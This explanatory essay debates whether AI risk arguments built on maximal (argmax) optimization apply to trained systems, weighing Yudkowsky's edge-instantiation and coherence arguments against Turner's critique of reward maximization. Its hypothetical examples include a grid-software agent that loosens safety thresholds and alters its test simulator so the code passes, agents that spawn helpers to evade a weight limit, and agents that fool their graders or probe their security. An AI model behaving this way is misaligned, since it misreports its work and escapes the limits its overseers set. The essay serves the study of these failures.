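# Whether assuming maximal optimization overstates the risks of trained AI systems

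## What maximal optimization means and where the dispute lies

Maximal optimization means choosing, from all available options, the one that scores highest on some measure. Mathematicians call this operation argmax. Much theory about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) reasons about an agent that chooses this way. The argument is that if the agent's objective differs even slightly from what its designers want, it will choose the plan that exploits the difference most, and that plan may be disastrous. Current AI systems are produced by training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network step by step until its outputs score better. Critics say that these systems do not search for the best possible plan, so the predicted disasters follow from the assumption of maximal optimization and are little guide to how real systems behave. Defenders answer that real systems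 get closer to maximal optimization as they become more capable.

The argument depends on a gap between the true objective, which is what the designers want, and the proxy objective, which is the measurable stand-in that the system optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy objective rewards having fewer outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Its score improves while the danger of a serious blackout grows. Most recorded cases of systems scoring well in unintended ways are harmless, as Marklund and colleagues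 acknowledge, and designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have seen it.

The gap between the proxy and the intended goal matters more under argmax than under milder kinds of choice. Someone who picks a decent plan from a handful of candidates will seldom choose the one plan that the proxy scores far too highly. An argmax over all plans returns that plan if its score is the highest, and the highest scores tend to lie at extremes of the solution space that nobody had in mind. The alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats this tendency as a problem in its own right in *Edge instantiation*.

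Every real system is a bounded agent, with limited computation, knowledge and search. Unbounded analysis is the study of what a program would do with unlimited computing power. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a chess program that would play perfectly by following every legal line of play to its end, which no physical computer can do. His description clarified what the problem of playing chess consists of, but for decades it was a poor guide to the moves of actual programs. Early programs blundered in ways peculiar to their own shortcuts, while later ones came much closer to playing only good moves, so this history gives some support to both sides of the dispute.

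The standard unbounded agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment, and its hypotheses about that environment are all the computer programs that could be producing them. Simpler programs start with exponentially more weight, and each observation updates the weights by Bayes' rule. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives AIXI's rule for acting as an argmax, meaning that AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, averaging across the hypotheses by weight and assuming the best choice at every later step. AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments under those starting weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025)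 warns that with a bad set of starting weights, AIXI may never come to act optimally. No computer could run AIXI because the calculation is uncomputable, and Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. Theorists nevertheless use AIXI as a model of powerful goal-driven AI, according to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). Yudkowsky (2015) compared it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but which students have to understand before anything more complicated.

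### A formula that joins the two ends

Nothing in AIXI's rule keeps its choices near any ordinary way of behaving. Trained systems usually do start from such a place, the base policy, which is the behaviour a system has before anyone optimizes it against a proxy. For a chatbot the base policy is a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score becomes the proxy. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, sets out the usual form of this step, which rewards a high score and charges a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The same trade-off, arranged slightly differently, runs from one end of the debate to the other:

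choose P to maximize λ · E[proxy] − KL(P ‖ base policy)

P is a probability distribution over behaviours, E[proxy] is the average proxy score of behaviours drawn from P, and λ is a number that is at least zero. Marklund and colleagues write the objective this way and call λ optimization pressure. Gans multiplies the penalty by λ instead, so his λ is the reciprocal of the one here.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over behaviours x drawn from P, of the logarithm of P(x) divided by the base policy's probability of x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, grows as P concentrates on behaviours that the base policy rarely produces, and becomes infinite if P gives any probability to a behaviour that the base policy never produces. With natural logarithms, putting all the probability on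 an output that the base policy produces half the time gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the base policy produces that output one time in fifty, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.91.

The formula has an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero for each behaviour, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one, yields

P(x) ∝ base(x) · exp(λ · proxy(x))

The odds between any two behaviours under P are their odds under the base policy, multiplied by the exponential of λ times the difference in their scores. At λ = 0 the multiplier is one, so P is the base policy. As λ grows without limit, even a tiny difference in score eventually outweighs any odds against it, so P approaches argmax, with all the probability moving to the highest-scoring behaviour that has nonzero probability under the base policy.

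### Three outputs

In an example from Gans's appendix, a base policy produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true value with a spurious feature that is strong in the third output, giving scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output therefore scores highest, by 0.02. Gans calculates the average true value at the base policy and at the limit. The table's intermediate values are this report's own calculations from the formula.

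| λ | Probability of output 1 | Probability of output 2 | Probability of output 3 | Average proxy score | Average true value | KL from base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 160 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.630 | 0.65 | 1.62 |
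| 300 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.639 | 0.43 | 3.51 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.40 | 3.91 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. The true value also rises until λ is just under 30, then falls, and from about λ = 121 it is lower than before any optimization. Theorists call it a Goodhart failure when pushing the proxy higher makes the true objective worse. An analysis of the limit gives only the last row, 0.4, which is correct for the limit but omits the range where optimization helped.

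The true value starts to fall late because the two errors in the base policy's ranking differ in size. Output 1 scores 0.14 higher than output 2 on the proxy, so mild pressure is enough to drive out output 2, which is a real improvement. Output 3 scores only 0.02 higher than output 1, so changing their odds by the same factor takes seven times the pressure, and output 3 also starts out rare. At any λ, the slope of the true value equals the covariance between the true value and the proxy under the distribution at that λ. Gans notes that this covariance is positive under the base policy, so a designer who tested the proxy on ordinary outputs would have found it informative. The covariance stays positive until the true value peaks and is negative afterward, by which time the outputs are no longer ordinary.

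Gans chose an example in which maximal optimization goes wrong. The formula doesn't guarantee that quality falls as λ grows, and the limit would have been harmless if the top-scoring output had also been the best one. The particular values of λ don't carry over to other cases either, since doubling every proxy score has the same effect as doubling λ. Researchers have measured curves that rise and then fall in trained language models, but where a real system sits on its curve is an empirical question.

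The relationship between λ and capability is also uncertain. Marklund and colleagues treat lowering λ as a way of constraining what the agent can do. But a more capable system might also think of behaviours absent from the base policy, which the formula leaves out because it holds the list of behaviours fixed. Training also at best approximates the exact solution, so a critic can accept every result in the table and still doubt that any of them describes a trained network.

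### Forecast and design target

People who argue over the limit often conflate two questions. The first is a forecasting question about whether trained systems will behave as the limit describes, or nearly so. The second is an engineering question about whether a system should be safe at the limit, whether or not it ever gets there. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* credits the researcher Mary Phuong with a similar distinction, between expecting things to go badly and choosing to work on the cases in which they do. Cryptographers choose to work on the bad cases. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although they know that usually nobody does, because a method that is secure under that assumption is also secure in any milder case.

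Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an entry in an online collection of writing on AI alignment, applies this attitude to argmax-like agents. Suppose an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If its code would then do harm, the entry counts that as a bug, however unlikely the scenario is. It compares this to a space agency learning that its rocket's engines would explode during a certain alignment of the planets. The engineers would fix the code even if that alignment were a century away, because the crash exposes some general case that the program handles wrongly.

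In the three-output example, the two questions call for different information. Forecasting requires knowing λ and how common the bad output is. If output 3 were a hundred times rarer, the λ at which it becomes as likely as output 1 would rise from about 160 to about 390, though the true value would still approach 0.4 as λ grows. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* makes a related point about training. The mere existence of a flaw matters when an adversary is searching for it, but the training algorithm is not an adversary, so what matters is how common harmful networks are among those it might find. A designer can ignore λ and look for the error in the proxy. If output 3's score is lowered from 0.64 to 0.60, the true value climbs toward 0.9 as λ grows, without ever falling.

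Offering the limit as a design target therefore gives no evidence that systems now in use will fail, and designers may still need to consider the limit even if trained systems are far from argmax. The two questions are still related, because designing for the limit takes effort. A commenter on the Arbital entry considered a system of many parts in which one becomes omniscient and the others do not, and replied that the usefulness of designing for such a gap depends on how plausible large gaps are. The cryptographer's defence also applies only while the problem still looks solvable under worst-case assumptions. If no proxy can be made safe at the limit, requiring safety there rules out systems that would have done well at λ = 30.

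There are three positions on these questions. Yudkowsky and others hold that capable systems will come close enough to argmax to fail in the same ways, so designers should remove any flaw that appears at the limit, even one that does little harm in weak systems. Critics hold that training does not produce a maximizer of a proxy, so the limit predicts poorly how trained systems will behave. Many of them also consider it a misleading design target. A third group wants to measure optimization pressure and restrict it with a KL penalty, early stopping or quantilizers, which choose at random among the better-scoring behaviours of a base policy. In the example, this group would stop near λ = 30, but they would have to find that point without knowing the true values.

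## The case for designing against an unlimited optimizer

The case for designing against an unlimited optimizer comes mainly from articles that Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital in the mid-2010s. It consists of four separate arguments, about research method, edge instantiation, coherence and safety testing. The arguments about method and testing could be sound even if no trained system ever came close to maximal optimization. The arguments about edge instantiation and coherence matter for trained systems only if growing capability moves them some way toward it.

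### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

Anyone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it on a real computer either, because the unlimited machine can do everything the real one can. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a chess move does not. Poe lacked the idea of searching a tree of possible moves, and a faster machine would not have made up for that. In *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2015) used this episode to explain how his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose its research problems.

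MIRI looked for problems that researchers could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. One example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that each bond to four others. In 2015 nobody knew how to write that program, and more computing power would not have helped. Researchers did know, in principle, how to get the highest score from an indestructible box that hands out points. A bounded version of AIXI could do it using only the score that each of its hypotheses about the box predicts. A diamond maker would have to find the carbon atoms within its hypotheses and count their bonds, even after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles.

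The box that gives the score has to be indestructible because a search through all plans is likely to find one that breaks it open and makes it give the highest score forever. AIXI has the same flaw. Hutter had specified AIXI completely, so nobody could answer the criticism by revising what the proposal meant, which is easier to do when a proposal is written in ordinary words.

*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) describes assuming unlimited computing power as relaxing a constraint. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem cannot be harder. But designers don't have to use the extra computing power, so if AIXI fails and some simpler program would succeed, AIXI's failure is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

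This qualification limits what the argument can show about trained systems. If some trained network were safe, running it on the Jupiter-sized computer, with most of the machine idle, would also solve the relaxed problem. So when researchers cannot name a solution, either none exists or they have one and cannot recognize it. The argument shows only that they do not understand the problem well enough to tell which. MIRI considered that reason enough to worry, because it thought that building a powerful system without understanding why it works was dangerous in itself.

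Soares (2016) argued in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that if the heuristics in a practical system approximate a method that would not work, they probably won't work well either. This argument is only as strong as the claim that the heuristics approximate the method. A good chess program approximates Shannon's perfect player, at least in the moves it chooses, but it is disputed whether a chatbot approximates a maximizer of anything.

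Some readers of MIRI's essay doubted that extra computing power makes a problem easier to think about. The commenter jacob_cannell argued that a designer with vast computing power will try to model the distant future, which branches so much that nobody can define a sensible measure of value over it. So8res replied that the designer could leave the extra power unused. Kaj_Sotala agreed but thought that assuming unlimited computing power could still lead researchers to the wrong questions. AIXI reasons as if there were one true model of the world, so it makes sense to ask what happens to its concept of carbon when that model changes. A system with limited resources would switch among several models with different levels of detail, so the question would have to be asked differently.

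Advocates of unbounded analysis admit that it has other pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a test would expose are more likely to survive. A theorist may also simplify away the confusing part of a problem or hide it in a symbol, and has probably done so if the paper was very easy to write. In research on agents that design their own successors, for example, one could assume that the agent simulates its successor exactly. The agent must then be larger than the successor, which excludes the interesting case of an agent that builds something more capable than itself. Or one could add a term for the expected utility of everything that alters the agent's own hardware, without ever explaining how to calculate it.

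A reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that was assessing MIRI's papers, objected to relying on guarantees in the limit, because a system that eventually behaves well can still behave badly with any actual amount of computation. The property under review allowed a system to claim certainty about something it had not proved, as long as more computation would correct the error. Soares accepted that the perfect is the enemy of the good, and said that the work used simple models to fill basic gaps in the theory of reasoning. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not answer the reviewer's objection.

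### Edge instantiation and the cauldron

Edge instantiation is a claim about what the highest-scoring plans look like. Yudkowsky's main example is based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an AI agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to pour in about four buckets of water and stop.

In the simplest version, the agent's score rises with the amount of water connected to the inside of the cauldron. Four thousand buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workplace. The designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. This still allows the intended plan, because four ten-litre buckets weigh about 40 kilograms. But the agent can build other agents without moving more than 50 kilograms itself, those agents can build more, and together they flood the workplace again. With one extreme plan forbidden, another extreme plan scores highest. Yudkowsky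 calls this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem.

The designers then set the agent's utility at 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and at 0 otherwise, so that extra water earns nothing more. The agent still cannot be certain that the cauldron will be full, since the pouring might go wrong or someone might take water out. To maximize expected utility, it must therefore maximize the probability of success. If the ordinary plan succeeds with probability 99.9%, and a crowd of agents that keep refilling the cauldron raises this to 99.99%, the agent chooses the crowd. Yudkowsky argues that even an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold could still flood the room if some stage of its search favours extremes.

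These versions need very different amounts of optimization. Suppose the base policy is a hundred times more likely to produce the ordinary plan than the extreme one, and we rescale the first agent's score so that four buckets are worth 1 point and 4,000 are worth 1,000. Under the formula for P, the two plans become equally likely when λ times the difference in their scores equals ln 100, or about 4.6. The difference is 999 points for the first agent, so λ has to be only about 0.005. It is 0.0009 for the agent with the 0-or-1 utility, so λ has to be about 5,100. A crude objective can therefore fail under slight optimization if the system can produce the extreme plan at all, while a carefully capped objective fails only in a system that acts on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

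In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave a general reason to expect extreme plans to score well. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. One reason is that the variables often compete for the same resources. For example, Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that filling space with molecule-sized smiley faces would produce the most smiles, since material used to make one face larger cannot go into making another.

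Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a formal version of this argument. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources prevent them all from being high at once, and a robot optimizes a proxy that counts only some of them. If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that counts, and score higher.

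"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. The website optimizes a proxy based on ad revenue and engagement quality, which leaves out content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose that each attribute has a minimum of zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. As the website shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14 at the proxy's maximum, where revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero.

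Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that true utility can fall below any given level if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and pushing any attribute to an extreme lowers overall utility. Both results assume what they call complete optimization, meaning that the robot eventually drives its proxy to the maximum, or upward forever if there is no maximum. This assumption excludes a website that stopped at 20, which would have done only good.

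Adding the missing attributes to the proxy does not always remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction but weighs them differently from its owners, so its best plan can sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper proves that such proxies can exist but does not show how often training would produce one.

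Yudkowsky names two premises behind edge instantiation. One is the orthogonality thesis, which here means that a powerful maximizer does not automatically pursue what its designers meant. An agent could understand that they wanted four buckets and still rank its plans by something else. The other premise is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring plan would be the one people wanted, however extreme it looked. If both premises hold, a hard search through many plans under an incomplete objective is likely to find something people would hate, though neither premise implies that trained systems search that hard.

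Yudkowsky calls the problem "much less severe" for less advanced agents. An agent with few options may be able to produce smiles only by making people happy, though it may later gain other ways. But weak systems also find unintended solutions. In a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, which MIRI cites, an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillator produced a circuit that acted as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The search was nowhere near an argmax over all possible devices, and the result did no harm.

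A good safety record among weak systems is poor evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects such systems to show either no failures or ones that are easy to patch. A different test is whether failures become worse as systems search more widely, as he predicts. He lists an agent with limited optimization at every stage as a possible remedy, but considers how to build one an open problem. His disagreement with people who want to restrict optimization pressure is therefore partly about whether anyone knows how to do it.

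### Why optimization might remove incoherence

The coherence argument gives a reason to expect more capable systems to come closer to the ideal. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* begins with someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for each taxi ride to a preferred city. After three rides, the traveller has spent $150 and is back where they started. No assignment of values to the three cities fits these preferences.

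Some inconsistencies are harder to spot. Given a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Given a choice between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, most people take the chance at $5 million. Write u for utility and let the utility of receiving nothing be zero. Someone who makes both choices must have

u($1 million) > 0.9 · u($5 million) and 0.1 · u($1 million) < 0.09 · u($5 million)

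Multiplying the second inequality by ten gives the reverse of the first, so no utility function fits both. Such a person can also lose money. Suppose two ten-sided dice decide the outcome, and either gamble can win only if the first shows a nine. Before the roll, the person pays a cent to swap the 10% gamble for the 9% one. If the nine comes up, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the person pays another cent to switch back.

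A family of theorems in decision theory generalizes these cases. They show that if no consistent set of probabilities and utilities fits an agent's behaviour, the agent will in some situations choose something clearly worse than an available alternative. Arbital adds that optimization should remove such behaviour because of the losses it causes, even if nobody aims at rationality for its own sake. The agent may notice that it is wasting money, its programmers may object to the taxi fares, or reinforcement learning may favour a version of the agent that stays put.

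Arbital's claim concerns large errors that a human could predict in advance. If a human can foresee an error, a more powerful agent can too, and if the error is damaging, the agent has a reason to correct it. This claim is weaker than a prediction that powerful agents will be perfectly rational. Perfect rationality would take too much computation. For example, an agent may give a theorem a low probability and later give a higher one to the theorem together with a lemma, because the lemma makes a proof easier to see, even though the two together cannot be more probable than the theorem alone.

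This argument applies to agents that have undergone strong and general optimization. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński write that the process that produces powerful agents may optimize them this way, or the agents may do it to themselves afterward. Yudkowsky put the probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival would be this optimized at 75%. The main exception is a system that people make powerful by applying large amounts of computing power to known algorithms, and then somehow keep from modifying itself or creating other agents.

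It is hard to say whether current AI training fits this exception. Developers apply large amounts of computing power to known algorithms, but the training algorithm is itself an optimizer. A commenter on an older version of Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* tried several readings of "strong, general optimization pressures" without settling on one.

Arbital acknowledges other loopholes. Training might overlook a particular kind of incoherence, although the agent would also have to leave it uncorrected. Some incoherence might do the agent no harm. A better theory of rational choice could also remain undiscovered. Arbital therefore advises developers not to let safety depend on an agent becoming coherent. Soares warns that they should not casually let it depend on a particular irrationality either, since an advanced system will have reasons to correct it.

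Even a perfectly coherent agent need not search all possible plans. Someone who always prefers to stay in Berkeley never wastes taxi fares travelling in a circle, and an agent can consistently rank a dozen familiar ways of filling a cauldron without considering any that cause a flood. Coherence leads to edge instantiation only when combined with a wide search and a flawed objective. Researchers can measure whether more capable models are more coherent.

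### The omnipotence test

Arbital defends the omnipotence test even though no real system will ever be omniscient or all-powerful. It argues that designers who rely on a system's limits have to know what those limits are, and that they cannot be very confident about the limits of an advanced agent. For example, if safety depends on a programmer having time to press a pause button, it depends on an estimate of how quickly the system can gain new abilities. A system that instead pauses by itself when it detects an ability nobody has approved passes the test, even if it doesn't know how to use unlimited power well.

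A system can also pass the test by considering only the kinds of plan its users have approved, so new options make no difference until the users approve them. But a system with a list of forbidden plans can use any new option the list omits, as the designers of the 50-kilogram rule discovered. A system also fails the test if it searches for a way around its security measures, even if the designers are sure that the search will fail.

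Designers may still use a system's limits as a second safeguard. In Arbital's example, they build an agent whose goals give it no reason to make unapproved contact with the outside world, then put its hardware in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. They design each safeguard on the assumption that the other will fail.

The commenter who doubted that one part of a system would become vastly more capable than the rest also argued that designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is tolerable. Someone asked in reply what mechanism would keep the system safe if a larger gap appeared. Another reader then pointed out that the commenter had called the scenario unlikely, not safe. So the disagreement is partly about whether a low probability is good enough. Engineers may accept an estimated tolerance for a bridge because they have tested many bridges, but nobody has comparable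 experience with highly capable AI.

If designers cannot put a reliable ceiling on capability, imagining a system as omnipotent is a useful test because it shows where a design depends on such a ceiling. The test can be useful even if no trained system comes near omnipotence, but there must be a definite answer to what the system would do if every outcome were available. A program that ranks outcomes and picks the best would pick the one it ranks highest. But a network that writes text may contain no ranking of outcomes, and a critic could reasonably object that imagining it as omnipotent means imagining a different system.

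The test also rejects some designs that would have been safe in use. A system that pauses at every new ability will be slow, and some useful systems can't pass at all. In the three-output example, the system at λ = 30 has an average true value of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the base policy, but it fails the test because its true value falls to 0.40 at the limit. Designers who insist on a pass may lose little if they can correct the proxy, but otherwise they must go back to the base policy and give up 0.12 in average true value.

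Whether that is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the system will leave λ = 30 and run to the limit. On average, the system does better than the base policy if 0.12 is greater than 0.46p, so p has to be below about 26%. If the outcome at the limit is instead a disaster with a value of −100, p has to be below about 0.12%, or one chance in 840, and designers would need very good evidence to be that confident. The test is easiest to justify when the possible loss is that large. When the worst result is a poor answer from a chatbot, insisting on safety at the limit can mean giving up a useful system for very little protection.

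## The case that trained systems are not that kind of optimizer

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the fullest case against treating trained systems as maximizers in a series of essays published in 2022. He agrees with Yudkowsky that an agent searching all possible plans under an imperfect objective would find a disastrous one, and he doubts that anyone will write an objective good enough to prevent this. He concludes that nobody should try to build such an agent, but he sees no general reason why training would produce one by accident.

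### What reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its network so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Textbooks often describe the system as trying to maximize its reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this description confuses the cause of learning with its result. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He claims that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents.

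REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, shows what he has in mind. Suppose the network takes action a in situation s and receives reward R. The algorithm then changes the network's adjustable numbers, written together as θ:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log P(a | s)

Here P(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action, ∇ log P(a | s) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and α is a small constant. The reward R determines how far θ moves in that direction. The rule does not feed R to the network as an input, and the network need not represent R at all. Averaged over many actions, the steps increase expected reward, but the rule does not specify what computation inside the network will produce the increase.

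Turner gives the example of a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A trainer rewards each success by pressing a button. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing the rubbish, the bin and its arm movements, so the updates strengthen tendencies such as grabbing any rubbish in view. Even if the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it would have no motive to press the button unless earlier rewards had strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of reward. A robot that collects rubbish because it values a clean room also has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

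One objection is that training selects networks for high reward and should therefore favour those that pursue it. Turner answers that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal. Selection also favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a target, and the target is the only red object around, then agents that pursue reward, the target or red objects all do equally well in training. This shows that reward is one of several goals a trained agent might have, but not that it is an unlikely one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and an agent that has it needs no further reasoning to connect it with scoring well.

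Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will end up maximizing reward. Turner replies that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel across the world to take the most rewarding drug. The guarantees require far more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive. He similarly dismisses AIXI because he knows of no training process that produces systems more like it as they improve.

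In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly from reward without learning a model of the environment to plan with.

Even within that scope, the argument gives little reassurance about the situations that training covers. In the three-output example, the worst output has a probability of 94% at λ = 300, whether or not anything inside the network represents the proxy. A network can therefore fail in the way the formula predicts without being a reward optimizer. Turner's distinction matters more in new situations, where a habit of collecting rubbish and a desire for reward would lead to different actions.

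### Why Turner calls argmax a trap

Turner's second argument is about designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. He calls the agent a grader-optimizer if a high score is its main or only goal. The grader can be a physical device that the agent could tamper with, or a mathematical function, such as the number of diamonds that a very wise person would expect from a plan.

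Every grader makes errors, so choosing the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high. This effect, known as the optimizer's curse, grows with the number of plans. If all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of five plans will have a score about 1.2 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand about 3.2 points too high. Real graders can be wrong by much more. If the grader is a group of people who deliberate about each plan, some sequence of actions would probably impair their thinking and make them return an enormous number. A search for the highest-scoring of all possible plans would include that sequence.

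Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, was 95% confident that graders of real-world tasks will have such weaknesses. He noticed that simple goals seem no easier to grade safely than complicated ones. Researchers have not found a safe grader for human values, or for making diamonds or putting a single strawberry on a plate. If the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, the strawberry task should be easier. He infers that most of the difficulty comes from requiring the grader to be right about every plan that a very capable agent could think of. One trivial exception is a grader that gives 1 to one exact sequence of movements and 0 to everything else. It cannot be fooled, but its designers must already know the plan they want.

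MIRI has a practice of studying problems as if computing power were unlimited, and theorists assumed an argmax agent partly to make the diamond problem easier. But an argmax agent must consider every plan, and Turner thinks a sensible agent would leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored. The assumption may therefore make a solvable problem unsolvable by excluding the solution. In *Inner and outer alignment*, he tentatively conjectures that edge instantiation is an artifact of assuming that agents must be grader-optimizers, though he does not defend this there.

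Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner's real target was simple graders that never change. A grader could also penalize a plan for being suspicious, whatever its predicted results, and could learn from its mistakes. After they talked, Turner blamed part of the disagreement on his own unclear writing and explained that he doesn't object to an agent that uses a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but their goal is to have fun, and a plan that merely got a high rating wouldn't satisfy them. This clarification makes the argument more plausible but also narrower, since it now applies only to systems for which the score is the goal, rather than to every system that scores plans and picks the best.

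### The child who wants a high evaluation

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose child has been misbehaving at school. If she could choose what the child cares about, she could make the child want to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or simply want to work hard and behave well.

At first both children study and stay out of trouble. But the mother's judgment has flaws. For example, she likes the gym teacher, so she rates plans a little too highly if they involve being near that teacher. The child who wants high evaluations learns this and starts to hang around the gym. As he becomes more intelligent he finds larger errors, until he discovers some argument or strange sequence of symbols that would make her give an absurdly high rating. By then his behaviour has nothing to do with school. The other child may be just as intelligent and know about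 the same errors, but he has no reason to exploit them, because that would not get any work done.

The second child still plans ahead. In Turner's account, he hears his friends at school discussing a video game, predicts that he will daydream about it in his mathematics class, and makes an excuse to leave the conversation. He has compared possible futures and chosen the one in which he works more, without searching for the plan that his own judgment would rate highest. Turner argues that an agent that can think about its own thinking will also avoid ideas likely to mislead it. For example, an agent that values diamonds can predict that searching through highly manipulative plans might fool it and leave it with fewer diamonds, so it improves its manufacturing methods instead.

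Turner cites humans as evidence that such minds are possible. People acquire values without anyone first writing down an objective that would be safe to maximize, and most do not spend their lives trying to trick their own judgment. The evidence is limited, because human intelligence varies over a narrow range and people sometimes exploit their own reward systems. One commenter on Turner's later work cited modern food, which manufacturers have made more rewarding than anything people ate in earlier centuries. Turner has also admitted that he lacks a satisfactory program for a reflective planner of the kind he describes.

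Byrnes objected that the story hides the conflict by leaving out the programmer. If a programmer wants diamonds and the AI acquires a slightly different concept of diamonds, it may find a way to produce huge numbers of objects that fit its concept but not the programmer's. The AI would consider this an excellent idea, even though the programmer would see it as exploiting an edge case. Similarly, the child who values hard work will not try to fool himself, but that does not help his mother if he values something different from what she meant.

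### Values that fail in some situations

Turner's answer depends on an unusual definition of a value, as something that influences decisions in certain circumstances. Someone who values candy has thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for candy when they see it, or planning to get some when they are hungry and know it is nearby. They would still value candy if they lost one of these tendencies, such as salivating when they hear the word "candy", or if some tendencies became a bit weaker or began to respond to sweets in general.

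On this definition, a value is a set of tendencies that direct a person's planning, not a quantity that the planning tries to increase, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if someone maximized it. Turner gives the example of two students, one who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning. The first spends more time on test-taking tricks, and the second sometimes forgets a quiz while reading advanced physics, but both will probably get good grades and learn a lot. A small change in a person's mixture of motives usually changes their life only slightly, whereas an argmax agent with a slightly wrong objective might do something unrecognizable.

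Someone who controls what an agent sees can still lead it into a situation where these values produce the wrong behavior. Turner argues that the agent does not look for such situations itself, so they should remain rare unless an adversary is involved.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepted that losing one small tendency would do no harm, but he worried about training that adds a wrong one. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and rewards an AI for a plan that produced them, the AI may come to favour plans that produce pictures. An AI whose successful plans involved the thought that they would make pretty, transparent rocks may end up filling the universe with quartz. If values direct the planning of a very capable agent, as Turner says, then the agent will use all of its capability to pursue any wrong value it has.

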